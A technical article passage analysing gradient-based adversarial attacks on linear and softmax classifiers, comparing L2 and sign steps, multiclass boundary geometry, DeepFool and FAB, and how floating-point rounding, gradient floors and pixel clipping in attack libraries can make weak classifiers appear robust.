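Galloway and colleagues also tried an attack based on the L2 step. They divided the gradient by its L2 length, multiplied it by 100 and then clipped the change at each pixel to between −0.25 and +0.25. This attack gave an error of 58.9% and a mean L2 distortion of 4.00%, compared with 59.1% and 4.57% for the sign step.

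This was not a pure L2 step. Clipping removes most of the differences between pixels that the L2 step is supposed to keep, as a calculation for three pixels shows:

| Entry of the normalised gradient | Sign step of 0.25 | Multiplied by 100, then clipped | Pure L2 step of length 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.007 |

Any pixel whose normalised gradient entry is at least 0.0025 in size changes by the full 0.25. The root-mean-square entry on a digit is 1/28, or about 0.036, so with Gaussian weights about 94% of the pixels would reach the limit. The attack is therefore close to a sign step, except that it changes the least important pixels by less than 0.25. These pixels hardly affect the score, which explains why the error barely changed.

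With Gaussian weights, however, the distortion would have fallen by only 2–4%. The larger fall suggests that this classifier had many more weights close to zero, as expected when the edges of the images are nearly always blank.

Among all perturbations of the same L2 length that change no pixel by more than 0.25, the clipped step lowers the score of the correct class the most, so it is the best attack under both limits. But the 58.9% is not the error for an L2 step of 0.25, which would be far weaker, or for an L2 step of 7, which would be at least as strong as the sign step if pixel limits did not matter.

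Other experiments have used different digits or models. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) uses repeated sign steps to attack a logistic regression trained on 0s and 1s. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on pairs of classes, including digits, under both L2 and L∞ limits. Their kernel machines, which classify an input by its similarity to the training examples, withstood attacks better than ordinarily trained neural networks, by up to 70 percentage points on some pairs. These models are not linear in the pixels, so Yadav and colleagues needed an attack with many steps, and their results do not replace the figures of 99% and 59%.

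### A digit or noise

The two steps also look different when printed as images. The sign step of Goodfellow and colleagues is a patchwork of black and white pixels. They wrote that a person looking at it would not easily see a connection with the two digits, even though the classifier fitted the data well.

Galloway and colleagues disagreed, arguing that the pattern has a clear meaning, which taking signs partly hides. The sign step changes a pixel with a tiny weight as much as a pixel in the middle of a stroke. This produces a noisy border three to five pixels wide, where the weights are close to zero but nonzero. The L2 step keeps the relative sizes of the weights, so the border almost disappears and the strokes stand out. In their attacked images, an average 3 is clearly visible on top of each original 7, and an average 7 on top of each 3.

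A toy problem from Tanay and Griffin illustrates the mechanism. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. Their linear classifier learned weights near zero on the left and nearly equal weights on the right. An L2 step turns the right half grey and eventually changes it to the other colour, producing a genuine image of the other class. A sign step would also add meaningless black and white changes to the left half, unless the weights there were exactly zero.

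Galloway and colleagues are right about the effect of taking signs, but their classifier also had different weights from the 2014 one. Its training started from the class averages, so its weights already looked like digits. They could make out only something like a slightly rotated question mark in the 2014 weights, before the signs were taken. Part of the contrast between the two papers' images therefore comes from training.

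Tanay and Griffin kept the L2 direction but varied how strongly training penalised the weights. With a strong penalty, the weight vector was only about 4° away from the difference between the class averages, and it looked like a 3 with a 7 subtracted. With a weak penalty, the angle grew to about 83° and the weights looked like random noise. The boundary was also closer to the images, so a shorter step could cross it. Because the L2 step follows the weight vector, it shows a recognisable digit only if the weights do. The lowest test error came from an intermediate penalty.

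When the digit is visible, it is less clear that the attack has fooled the classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues expected people to read the attacked images easily, but Galloway and colleagues, using the same limit of 0.25 per pixel, found theirs ambiguous even to people. A long L2 step that draws a 7 over a 3 may not be a consistent attack in the sense of Vilucchio and colleagues, and "7" becomes a reasonable answer once the step is long enough.

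## Three or more classes: when the step misses the nearest boundary

With three or more classes, an L2 step longer than the margin can still fail. The gradient mixes the directions towards all the wrong classes, and the mixture may not point at the nearest boundary.

### The gradient with several classes

A linear classifier with K classes has a weight vector wₖ and a constant bₖ for each class. It computes a score for every class, sₖ = wₖ·x + bₖ, and predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

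pₖ = exp(sₖ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K))

If t is the true class, the cross-entropy loss is

J = −log pₜ = −sₜ + log(exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K))

The gradient of sₜ with respect to the input is wₜ. Differentiating the logarithm gives the sum of all the weight vectors, each multiplied by its class's probability. The gradient of the loss is therefore Σ pₖwₖ − wₜ. Because the probabilities add up to 1, wₜ equals Σ pₖwₜ, and the true class's own term cancels:

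g = Σ pₖ(wₖ − wₜ), summed over the wrong classes k

Each difference wₖ − wₜ is the direction in which class k gains on the true class fastest. The probabilities determine how much each direction contributes to the gradient, and they change with the input, so the gradient's direction now does too. With two classes, the sum has only one term, so the direction is fixed, as found earlier, and w is the difference between the two classes' weight vectors.

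Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018) derive the same sum in *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* for networks that are approximately linear near the input. They say that the sign step has no "clean interpretation" with several classes and does not take the most direct route to a wrong label. This applies to the L2 step too, because it follows the same gradient.

### The distance to the nearest boundary

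Comparing the true class with a single wrong class k is a two-class problem, with the score sₜ − sₖ and the weight vector wₜ − wₖ. The distance to the points where the two classes tie is

dₖ = (sₜ − sₖ) / ‖wₜ − wₖ‖₂

The margin d is the smallest of these distances over all wrong classes. In a proof, *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) describes the adversary as picking the class whose boundary is nearest.

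A tie between two classes does not always change the prediction, because a third class may score higher than both. Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and Ma (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Robust Multiclass Linear Classification under Gaussian Marginals*, study how to learn such classifiers from noisy labels, and they need a separate quantity for how much of the data lies near the part of a pairwise boundary where the prediction changes. The margin formula is unaffected. If a third class scored higher than the true class at the nearest tie, the straight path there would already have crossed the boundary between those two classes, so that boundary would be nearer. But for a targeted attack, dₖ is only a lower bound on the required step length, because a third class may have the highest score at the point where class k ties with the true class.

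Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, state the result as a certificate. No L2 perturbation of length up to ε can change the prediction if the predicted class's score exceeds every other class's score by more than ε times the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. The proof applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to each pair of classes. The certificate can be checked from the scores and weights without running an attack, and Steunou and colleagues recommend reporting the share of test points that pass it at each ε.

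### An example with three classes

Suppose an input at the origin, x = (0, 0), has true class 0. The weight vectors are w₀ = (0, 0), w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 4). The constants are 0, −2 and −4, which are also the scores at the origin, so the classifier predicts class 0 with a probability of 86.7%.

| Wrong class | Score gap | Length of weight difference | Distance to boundary | Probability | Contribution to gradient |
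|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 11.7% | (0.117, 0) |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1.6% | (0, 0.064) |

The margin is 1, and the shortest path to a boundary is straight up, towards class 2. But the gradient is (0.117, 0.064), which normalises to (0.879, 0.476), so it points mostly to the right, towards class 1.

By the angle rule, a step crosses the boundary with class k when its length exceeds dₖ divided by the cosine of the angle between the step and wₖ − wₜ. The required length is 2/0.879, or about 2.27, for class 1 and 1/0.476, or about 2.10, for class 2. The L2 step therefore flips the prediction only when ε exceeds about 2.10, more than twice the margin. The step crosses the nearest boundary first, but at a shallow angle and far from the point on it closest to the input.

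At ε = 1.2, the L2 step reaches (1.06, 0.57), where the scores are 0, −0.94 and −1.71. The classifier still predicts class 0, with a probability of 64%. A step of the same length straight up reaches (0, 1.2), where the scores are 0, −2 and 0.8, and the classifier predicts class 2 with a probability of 66%. For every ε between 1 and 2.10, the L2 step fails to change the prediction, although a step of the same length straight up would change it.

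The L2 step misses the nearest boundary because the linear approximation of the loss ranks the two directions in the wrong order. At ε = 1.2, it predicts a rise of 0.16 for the L2 step and 0.08 for the step straight up, but the actual rises are 0.31 and 1.07. With two classes, the approximation was also inaccurate, but it ranked the directions correctly everywhere.

### Why small score gaps count for more

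A wrong class k contributes a vector of length pₖ‖wₖ − wₜ‖₂ to the gradient. Doubling the weight difference doubles this length, but each extra point in the score gap divides it by e (about 2.7). The distance to the class's boundary is the score gap divided by the length of the weight difference, so a class with a large gap and an even larger weight difference can have a boundary close to the input and yet barely affect the gradient.

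In the example, the weight difference for class 2 is four times as long as the one for class 1. But class 2's score gap is larger by 2, so its probability is smaller by a factor of e², or about 7.4. Class 1 therefore contributes about 1.85 times as much to the gradient as class 2, even though its boundary is twice as far away.

The classifier's confidence now matters as well. Multiplying all the weights and constants by the same number leaves every boundary in place, and with two classes it had no effect on which steps succeed. With three classes it changes the probabilities and so turns the gradient:

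| Weights and constants multiplied by | Normalised gradient | Length needed for a flip | New class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.562, 0.827) | 1.21 | 2 |
| 1 | (0.879, 0.476) | 2.10 | 2 |
| 2 | (0.997, 0.073) | 2.01 | 1 |

As the multiplier grows, the gradient comes to depend only on the wrong class with the highest score, regardless of how far away its boundary is. Two classifiers that make identical predictions everywhere can therefore have different error rates under an L2 step of the same size. The one with the lower error may simply be more confident, with a gradient that points in a less useful direction for the attack.

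### Recomputing the gradient along the way

Many small steps end at the same point as one long step when there are two classes, but not in the three-class example. Suppose the attacker moves by 0.3 at a time and recomputes the gradient after each move. The limit stays at 1.2, so whenever a move takes the input farther than that from its starting point, the attacker pulls it straight back until the distance is 1.2.

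| Step | Direction above the horizontal | Point reached | Distance from start | Score of class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28° | (0.26, 0.14) | 0.30 | −3.43 |
| 2 | 36° | (0.51, 0.32) | 0.60 | −2.72 |
| 3 | 50° | (0.70, 0.55) | 0.89 | −1.80 |
| 4 | 68° | (0.81, 0.83) | 1.16 | −0.69 |
| 5 | 81° | (0.73, 0.95) | 1.20 | −0.19 |
| 6 | 85° | (0.62, 1.03) | 1.20 | 0.11 |

Every step brings the input closer to class 2, raises that class's probability and turns the gradient further towards it. The score of class 0 is always zero, so the prediction flips when the score of class 2 becomes positive, which happens at the sixth step. The first four steps, with a total length of 1.2, are not enough. The attacker also needs the last two, which move the input along the edge of the permitted circle.

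Recomputing the gradient at each step does not always help. Suppose a classifier has a single feature x, and its scores are 0 for the true class, x − 2 for class 1 and −4x − 4 for class 2. From x = 0, the boundary with class 1 is 2 to the right and the boundary with class 2 is 1 to the left. The gradient points right because class 1 is more probable than class 2. Moving right makes class 1 even more probable, so every later gradient also points right. If the attack can move at most 1.2 from its starting point, it ends at x = 1.2 however many steps it takes. The prediction there is still correct, although moving to x = −1.2 would have changed it.

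*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) gives a one-feature, three-class example of this kind. The attack takes many steps from a random permitted starting point. It succeeds from half of these points, so at least one of two attempts succeeds 75% of the time. In a more extreme version of the example, that rate falls to 25%.

Gowal and colleagues then repeated the test on a million random three-class linear classifiers, drawing the weights and constants uniformly between −1 and 1. The input was zero and the limit was 1. When a flip existed, two attempts found one 96.16% of the time. The attack always succeeded when both wrong classes were within reach, and succeeded 92.39% of the time when only one was. With more classes, the attack also did worse when fewer of them were within reach. Gowal and colleagues describe having few classes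 within reach as typical of good classifiers.

Gowal and colleagues' remedy, MultiTargeted, attacks each wrong class separately by raising sₖ − sₜ instead of the cross-entropy loss. On a linear classifier, this difference has the same gradient everywhere, wₖ − wₜ, and they prove that the method always finds the best attack if it tries every wrong class. Under an L2 limit, one step of length ε per wrong class is enough. If all K − 1 steps fail, no permitted perturbation changes the prediction, which a single failed step was enough to prove with two classes.

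### What happens when the step is longer

An attacker who keeps the original gradient direction can still force a flip by moving far enough, because the loss is a convex function of the input, meaning that its graph never falls below any of its tangents. The loss is convex because it is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials of the differences sₖ − sₜ, which are linear in x.

Let u be the normalised gradient at x. Along the ray x + εu, the loss starts with a slope of ‖g‖₂, and convexity keeps it on or above the starting tangent:

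J(x + εu) ≥ J(x) + ε‖g‖₂

The right-hand side grows without limit. But as long as the classifier predicts the true class, that class has the highest of the K probabilities, which must be at least 1/K, so the loss is at most log K. The prediction must therefore have flipped once

ε > (log K − J(x)) / ‖g‖₂

In the three-class example, this guarantees a flip for any step longer than about 7.2. The actual threshold is 2.10, so the bound is loose, but it proves that a threshold exists. The proof assumes that features may take any value and that the gradient is not exactly zero. With three classes, the gradient can be zero because the contributions of the other two classes can cancel. If the scores are 0, x − 1 and −x − 1, the gradient at x = 0 is zero and the L2 step has no direction, even though there are boundaries at x = −1 and x = 1.

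Once a step has carried a correctly classified input out of its class, a longer step in the same direction never brings it back. This is because the region of the true class is convex, meaning it contains the straight line segment between any two of its points. Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, prove convexity by noting that the scores at a point on the segment are a weighted average of the scores at its ends. If the true class has the highest score at both ends, it also has the highest score in between. If a step of length 2 flipped the prediction and one of length 3 restored it, the starting point and the end of the longer step would both lie in the true class's region with a point outside it between them, which convexity rules out.

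With a linear classifier, overshooting a boundary can move the input into a third class. Purdue University's lecture on minimum-distance attacks lists this result and also a return to the original class, which can happen with a curved boundary but not with a linear classifier. If the weights and constants in the three-class example are multiplied by 1.2, an L2 step between about 2.13 and 4.71 long gives class 1, and a longer step gives class 2. The difference doesn't matter for an untargeted attack, but an attack aimed at class 1 can overshoot it.

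The guarantee also covers only inputs that the classifier initially got right. With two classes, the L2 step pushes a misclassified input further into the wrong class, but with three it can correct the mistake. Suppose the scores are 0 for the true class, x + 0.01 for class 1 and −3x − 0.5 for class 2. At x = 0 the classifier narrowly predicts class 1. The gradient points left because the score of class 2 rises steeply in that direction, and a step of 0.05 gives the scores 0, −0.04 and −0.35. The loss has risen from 0.96 to 0.98, but the prediction is now correct. An error rate that includes inputs misclassified from the start can therefore fall slightly as ε grows.

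### Aiming at the nearest boundary

DeepFool avoids the problem by computing the distances first. For a linear classifier, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the region of the predicted class as a convex polyhedron, a shape with flat faces, and look for its nearest face. They calculate dₖ for every other class, choose the class with the smallest value, and move the input by

(sₜ − sₖ) / ‖wₖ − wₜ‖₂² · (wₖ − wₜ)

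In the example this is 4/16 · (0, 4) = (0, 1), the shortest perturbation that reaches a boundary.

On a neural network, DeepFool replaces each class's score with its linear approximation, moves to the nearest face of the resulting polyhedron and repeats until the prediction changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn that this greedy procedure may not find the smallest perturbation, but in their tests it found much smaller ones than the sign step did. On a convolutional network trained on MNIST, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 20% of the image's L2 norm, compared with 100% for the sign step. On GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, the figures were 0.19% and 4.7%.

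Only part of this difference comes from choosing a better boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured both attacks in the L2 norm, which puts the sign step at a disadvantage. They also used a single step size for all images, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of them, whereas DeepFool stopped on each image as soon as it crossed a boundary.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues suggest a rule for an attacker with a fixed limit on perturbation size, and apply it to L∞ attacks. The attacker computes the best perturbation toward each wrong class and uses the one that gives its class the largest lead over the true class, where a negative lead means the class is still behind. Under an L2 limit of ε, the final lead of class k is ε‖wₖ − wₜ‖₂ − (sₜ − sₖ). In the example with ε = 1.2, this is −0.8 for class 1 and +0.8 for class 2, so the attacker chooses class 2. This rule and DeepFool's may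 choose different classes when several are within reach, but on a linear classifier both change the prediction whenever the limit allows it.

### All ten digits

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear softmax classifier on all ten MNIST digits. A sign step of 0.25 gave an error rate of 99.9%, and the classifier's average confidence on the attacked images was 79.3%. Having nine wrong classes barely weakened the attack, although Goodfellow and colleagues note that a single perturbation usually cannot align with the weight vectors of all the classes.

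The likely reason is the size of the step. A sign step of 0.25 can have an L2 length of up to 7, which is long enough to cross a boundary even in a poor direction. The result shows that almost every image was either already misclassified or had a margin of at most 7. An L2 step of length 7 might not do as well, because with ten classes the two steps may move toward different boundaries. With two classes, the L2 step always does at least as well as a sign step of the same length.

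Bhagoji and colleagues measured how close the boundaries can be. They trained ten linear support vector machines on MNIST, one to separate each digit from the rest, and predicted the digit with the highest score. The classifier's accuracy on clean test images was 91.5%. They then attacked it with DeepFool's formula for the nearest boundary, at several L2 lengths:

| L2 length of the attack | Misclassified |
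|---|---|
| 0.16 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 86.6% |
| 0.5 | 99.04% |
| 1.3 | 100% |

A perturbation of length 0.5 spread evenly over the 784 pixels changes each pixel by only 0.018. An attack on Tanay and Griffin's two-class support vector machine needed a length of 4.6 to reach a similar error on 3s and 7s. Having nine wrong classes helps the attacker because the margin is the smallest of nine distances. But the training also differed, so the extra classes may explain only part of the gap.

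Training has a large effect on how long an attack must be to succeed. Bhagoji and colleagues retrained the classifier on images reduced to their 80 principal components, the directions in which the training images vary most. Accuracy on clean images fell slightly, to 90.64%, but an attack of length 0.5 succeeded on only 19.75% of images, and the length needed for a 50% error rose from 0.16 to 0.95. The original classifier had put large weights on directions in which the images barely vary. Such weights add little accuracy, but they lengthen the weight differences in the denominator of dₖ and so bring the boundaries closer.

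The attack also worked on smartphone sensor readings, which a similar classifier sorted into six activities, such as walking and sitting, with 96.7% accuracy. A step of length 0.5 succeeded on 77.3% of the readings, and succeeding on 90% required a length of 0.65.

These figures are for the best possible direction. Bhagoji and colleagues did not report the L2 step on the same linear classifiers, where it could have done no better. On a small neural network trained on the ten digits, they compared it with a stronger attack that searches for the smallest perturbation. At a length of 1.0, the L2 step succeeded on 41% of images and the stronger attack on about 65%. At 1.5, the figures were 72% and 90%. So for at least a fifth of the images, the L2 step missed a perturbation of length 1.0 that would have succeeded. On a network, both the curvature of the scores and the number of classes contribute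 to this gap, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

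## The attack in software: tiny gradients and clipped pixels

A two-class linear classifier changes its prediction whenever the L2 step is longer than the margin, but code meant to take this step does not always do so. It may move the input by much less than ε, or undo part of the move to keep the pixels within their permitted range, and either can make a weak classifier look robust.

### Steps that use the raw gradient

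*Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri et al., 2018) prints the one-step attack as x′ = x + ε·g under the heading of the fast gradient sign method, but the formula omits both the sign function and division by the gradient's length. The CleverHans 2.1.0 code has separate L∞, L1 and L2 versions of the attack, so the formula is a problem mainly for readers who program the attack themselves.

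In the earlier example with w = (3, 4) and a score of 12, the margin is 2.4 and the gradient's length is about 0.00003. A raw step with ε = 3 moves the input by less than 0.0001. To cross the boundary, ε must exceed 2.4 divided by the gradient's length, or about 78,000. Dividing w and b by 10 doesn't move the boundary but lowers the required ε to about 21, because the less confident classifier has a larger gradient.

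The raw step can also move the input farther than ε, so ε does not limit the size of the perturbation. With the original weights, the gradient is longer than 1 for any correctly classified input with a score below about 1.4. On the boundary its length is 2.5, so a raw step with ε = 1 moves the input by 2.5.

*Gradient Attacks*, a tutorial from AI Village, a community of security researchers and data scientists, demonstrates the problem on a neural network. The network was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and the gradients for the sample images had L2 lengths between 0.000002 and 0.003. The raw step barely changed the images, and the tutorial calls the attack "quite a failure". No single ε could move all the images by a similar distance, because the longest gradient was 1,500 times as long as the shortest. Dividing each gradient by its length gave a much higher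 success rate.

### A floor under the gradient's length

Dividing a gradient by its length is undefined when the length is zero, so programmers often set a minimum for the divisor. IRT SystemX's *Source code for advertrain.dependencies.cleverhans.utils* contains a copy of `optimize_linear`, the CleverHans function that turns a gradient into a step. For the L2 norm, the function adds up the squared gradient entries of each input and uses 10⁻¹² instead if the sum is smaller than that. It then divides the gradient by the square root of this value and multiplies by ε.

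If the gradient is at least 10⁻⁶ long, the step has length ε, as it should. If the gradient is shorter, the function divides by 10⁻⁶ anyway, and the step has length

ε · ‖g‖₂ / 10⁻⁶

With ‖w‖₂ = 5, the gradient's length falls below 10⁻⁶ at a score of about 15.4. Beyond that, the step shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 for each additional point of score. At a score of 20, the step is about 1% of ε, so crossing a margin of 4 requires an ε of about 390.

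The function gives no warning, because its check that the normalised gradient has length 1 compares the length with itself when the gradient is at the floor, and so always passes. The L1 branch has no such exception, so a gradient of zero stops the program with an error. The L∞ branch uses only the signs of the gradient entries and has no floor, so its step keeps its full size until the entries are exactly zero.

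The floor takes effect at a lower score when the attack processes several inputs together. IRT SystemX's *Coverage for robustAI/advertrain/dependencies/cleverhans/fast_gradient_method.py* (2025) computes the loss with PyTorch's default cross-entropy function, which averages over the batch. In a batch of 100 inputs, each input's gradient is therefore a hundredth of its usual length. Normalisation would cancel this factor if there were no floor. With the floor, the step starts to shrink at a score of about 10.8 instead of 15.4.

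The following calculation gives the ε needed for a flip when ‖w‖₂ = 5, ignoring rounding:

| Score | Margin | Raw gradient | With floor, one input | With floor, batch of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 97 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 2.4 | 78,000 | 2.4 | 7.8 |
| 16 | 3.2 | 5.7 million | 5.7 | 570 |
| 20 | 4 | 390 million | 390 | 39,000 |

A step of 3 flips the example with a score of 12 when the attacker runs that example alone, but not when the attacker runs the same example on the same classifier in a batch of 100.

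`clip_eta`, another function in the same file, applies the minimum of 10⁻¹² to the length itself instead of to its square. The same change in `optimize_linear` would lower the minimum length and raise the threshold for a single input from 15.4 to about 29. The momentum attack in CleverHans 2.1.0, a multi-step method, does not average the loss, and it divides the gradient by its mean absolute entry before normalising it. With w = (3, 4), its first step would keep its full length up to a score of about 43, apart from rounding.

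### Rounding in 32 bits

Models usually store numbers in 32 bits, which gives about seven significant digits. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the gradient of the cross-entropy loss in the form that shows why this matters. For a linear classifier it is

g = (pₜ − 1)·wₜ + Σ pₖwₖ, summed over the wrong classes k

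In exact arithmetic, this equals the sum of probability-weighted differences from the three-class calculation. But in 32-bit arithmetic, pₜ rounds to exactly 1 once the other probabilities add up to less than about 0.00000006. With two classes, this happens at a score of about 16.6. The term with wₜ then becomes zero, while the tiny probabilities in the other terms stay nonzero.

The effect depends on how the model divides its weights between the classes. In a two-class softmax model, only the difference between the two weight vectors affects the prediction. The three models below have the same difference, (3, 4), and with suitable constants they make identical predictions everywhere. At a score of 18 the margin is 3.6, but the computed gradients differ, even in code without a floor:

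| Weights of true class | Weights of wrong class | Direction of computed gradient | ε needed for a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (−3, −4) | (−0.6, −0.8) | 3.6 |
| (3, 0) | (0, −4) | (0, −1) | 4.5 |
| (3, 4) | (0, 0) | none, as g = 0 | no ε is enough |

Rounding rotates the gradient by 37° when each class has part of the weights, and makes it zero when the true class has all of them, in which case the input does not change. Using 64-bit numbers throughout raises the threshold from 16.6 to about 36.7, but the PyTorch code hosted by IRT SystemX converts every input to 32 bits before the attack.

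At still higher scores the small probabilities also become zero, which is called underflow. Croce and Hein note that single precision covers only exponents from roughly −127 to 127. These are powers of 2, so the limit corresponds to a score of about 88. Multiplying the weights and constant of the original example by 10 gives a score of 120, so its gradient is zero however the model stores its weights.

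Croce and Hein measured how much this can distort a test. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues (2019) with 100 steps under an L∞ limit of 0.031. They then repeated the attack after dividing the network's scores by 10, 100 and 1,000, which leaves every prediction unchanged. On 1,000 test images, they recorded how many gradient entries were zero and how many images withstood the attack. With the original scores, almost every entry was zero and the attack was ineffective. Rescaling alone made the assessment much more accurate.

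This is strong evidence that the arithmetic caused the apparent robustness, because nothing else changed. The test's sign steps use only the sign of each gradient entry, so a small gradient would not have stopped them unless it was exactly zero. An L2 step that divides by the gradient norm with a floor could fail earlier, while the gradient is still nonzero.

### Using the score difference instead

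The attacker can avoid tiny gradients by taking the gradient of the wrong class's score minus the true class's score. With two classes, this gradient is −y·w. It involves no exponentials, and in the example it has length 5 at every input. For a linear classifier, the attacker can read it from the weights. With more classes, MultiTargeted uses this score difference for each wrong class in turn.

Croce and Hein compared this score-difference loss with cross-entropy on networks trained to resist L∞ attacks. An average of 54.0% of images withstood their multi-step attack when it used cross-entropy, and 49.5% when it used the score difference. Part of the gap may come from the choice of direction rather than rounding. On networks trained to resist L2 attacks, the choice of loss made only a marginal difference, so vanishing gradients do not affect every test.

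Croce and Hein also proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the gap between the two highest scores by the gap between the highest and third-highest. Rescaling the model does not change this ratio. But it needs at least three classes, so it cannot replace the score difference for a classifier of 3s and 7s.

An attacker who wants to keep the cross-entropy loss can rescale the scores first. *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating Point* (2023) divides them by the gap between the two highest scores, treating that gap as a constant when computing the gradient. In the example, this changes the score from 12 to 1 and makes the gradient about 3,600 times as long. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, argue that the choice of 1 lacked a theoretical basis and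 derive a target that minimises an upper bound on the relative error. With two classes, their criterion gives a rescaled score of about 1.28, which lengthens the gradient by only another 4%. With three or more classes, rescaling also changes the gradient's direction, so the score difference is a cleaner choice of loss for a linear classifier.

### When clipping undoes the step

Even an exact step can fail if the features must stay within a range, usually 0 to 1 for pixel values. If the step takes a pixel to −0.4, the program clips it to 0. *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (Rauber and Bethge, 2020) points out that clipping shortens the perturbation whenever it changes a value, so the attack does not use its full allowance.

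Suppose a classifier has four features between 0 and 1, weights w = (1, 1, 1, 1) and constant b = −1. The input x = (0, 0, 1, 1) has true label +1 and a score of 1. The weight vector has length 2, so the margin is 0.5.

An L2 step of 0.8 subtracts 0.4 from every feature and gives (−0.4, −0.4, 0.6, 0.6), where the score is −0.6. The prediction flips, but this point is outside the permitted range. Clipping moves it to (0, 0, 0.6, 0.6), where the score is +0.2 and the prediction is correct again. The first two features were already at zero, so clipping removes their half of the score change. The remaining perturbation has a length of only 0.57.

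A better attack changes only the last two features. Subtracting 0.566 from each gives (0, 0, 0.434, 0.434), which has a score of −0.13. This perturbation also has length 0.8, but it stays within the range and flips the prediction. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary within the range subtracts 0.5 from each of the last two features and has length 0.707. A clipped L2 step needs a nominal ε of more than 1 to flip the prediction.

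The TensorFlow version of CleverHans has an option for this case, `clip_grad`, which ignores gradient entries for features that are already at a limit and that the step would push past it. In the example, it removes the first two entries before normalisation, so a step of 0.8 succeeds. The option is off by default. It applies only to features exactly at a limit, so clipping would still undo most of the step's change to a pixel with a value of 0.01.

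Rauber and Bethge solve the general problem by lengthening the step until its length after clipping is ε. They calculate the required multiplier, η, directly rather than by trial and error. The squared length after clipping is a sum with one term for each feature. Each term grows in proportion to η² until the feature reaches its limit, and then stays constant. The algorithm sorts the values of η² at which features reach their limits, finds the interval in which the sum equals ε², and solves a linear equation there. In the example, the sum is η²/2 until the last two features reach zero, so ε = 0.8 gives η = 1.13. The clipped result is the successful point (0, 0, 0.434, 0.434).

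For a two-class linear classifier, this rescaled step is the best attack that respects both the range and the L2 limit. Clipping gives each feature the permitted change δᵢ that minimises y·wᵢδᵢ + δᵢ²/(2c), where c is the multiplier applied to −y·w before clipping. The whole perturbation therefore minimises the sum over features, y·(w·δ) + ‖δ‖₂²/(2c). Any other permitted perturbation of the same or smaller L2 length has an equal or smaller second term, so if it lowered the score further, its total would be below the minimum, which is impossible.

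Saving the attacked image in 8 bits can also undo a step. If the original pixels were 8-bit values, rounding removes any change smaller than half of 1/255, or about 0.002. On a 784-pixel image of a digit, an L2 step spread evenly across the pixels would vanish completely if it were shorter than about 0.055.

### How FAB stays within the range

The Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, and it accounts for the feature limits from the start. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) builds the attack around a projection, which finds the closest point to x that lies on a given flat boundary and has every feature within its limits. For the L2 norm, this is the point where a clipped step of growing length first brings the score to zero. Finding it takes about as much computing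 time as sorting the features. In the example, the point is (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5), at the correct distance of 0.707.

DeepFool instead ignores the pixel limits when it projects onto the boundary, then clips the result. In the example, this gives (0, 0, 0.75, 0.75), with a score of 0.5. Repeating the two steps halves the score each time, so the input approaches the boundary but never crosses it. Adding the usual 2% overshoot to every move doesn't make it cross either, because each repetition still leaves 49% of the previous score.

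Some boundaries do not pass through the permitted range. If the constant in the example is +0.5 instead of −1, the score of x is 2.5 and the margin formula gives 1.25. But features cannot be negative, so every permitted input has a score of at least 0.5. FAB's projection then returns the corner of the range closest to the boundary, (0, 0, 0, 0). The score there is still positive, so no permitted perturbation of any length flips the prediction.

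On a neural network, FAB replaces the curved boundary with a flat approximation and repeats the projection. It projects both the current point and the original input, then takes a weighted average of the two results to keep the search near the original. It then steps slightly past the approximate boundary. Whenever the prediction changes, FAB moves the point 10% of the way back to the original input and continues from there, looking for a smaller perturbation.

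When there are several classes, FAB chooses which boundary to aim for next by distance, ignoring the limits on pixel values. Another boundary may be nearer once those limits apply. AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that Croce and Hein proposed in 2020, reduces this risk by using a version of FAB that targets nine wrong classes separately.

### What the libraries offer

Foolbox's L2 step has only one documented option, a random starting point within the permitted distance, which is off by default. On a two-class linear classifier without range limits, a random start cannot improve on the plain step, which already reaches the best point. Foolbox has versions of its random-noise attacks that use Rauber and Bethge's rescaling to reach the full length after clipping, but it lists no such version of the L2 step. Its DeepFool attack uses differences between scores by default, with cross-entropy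 as an alternative, so it can help check a suspiciously small cross-entropy gradient.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documents a version of AutoAttack in *art.attacks.evasion* that uses a different set of attacks from Croce and Hein's original. Its standard list replaces FAB with DeepFool and adds an ordinary multi-step gradient attack, so the two versions may give different results, especially when many pixels are at their limits. Users can supply their own list of attacks. Foolbox does not list FAB either, but Torchattacks has it for the L∞, L2 and L1 norms.

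| | Foolbox | Adversarial Robustness Toolbox |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting for clipping | Rescaled versions of noise attacks | DeepFool in place of FAB in the standard AutoAttack list |
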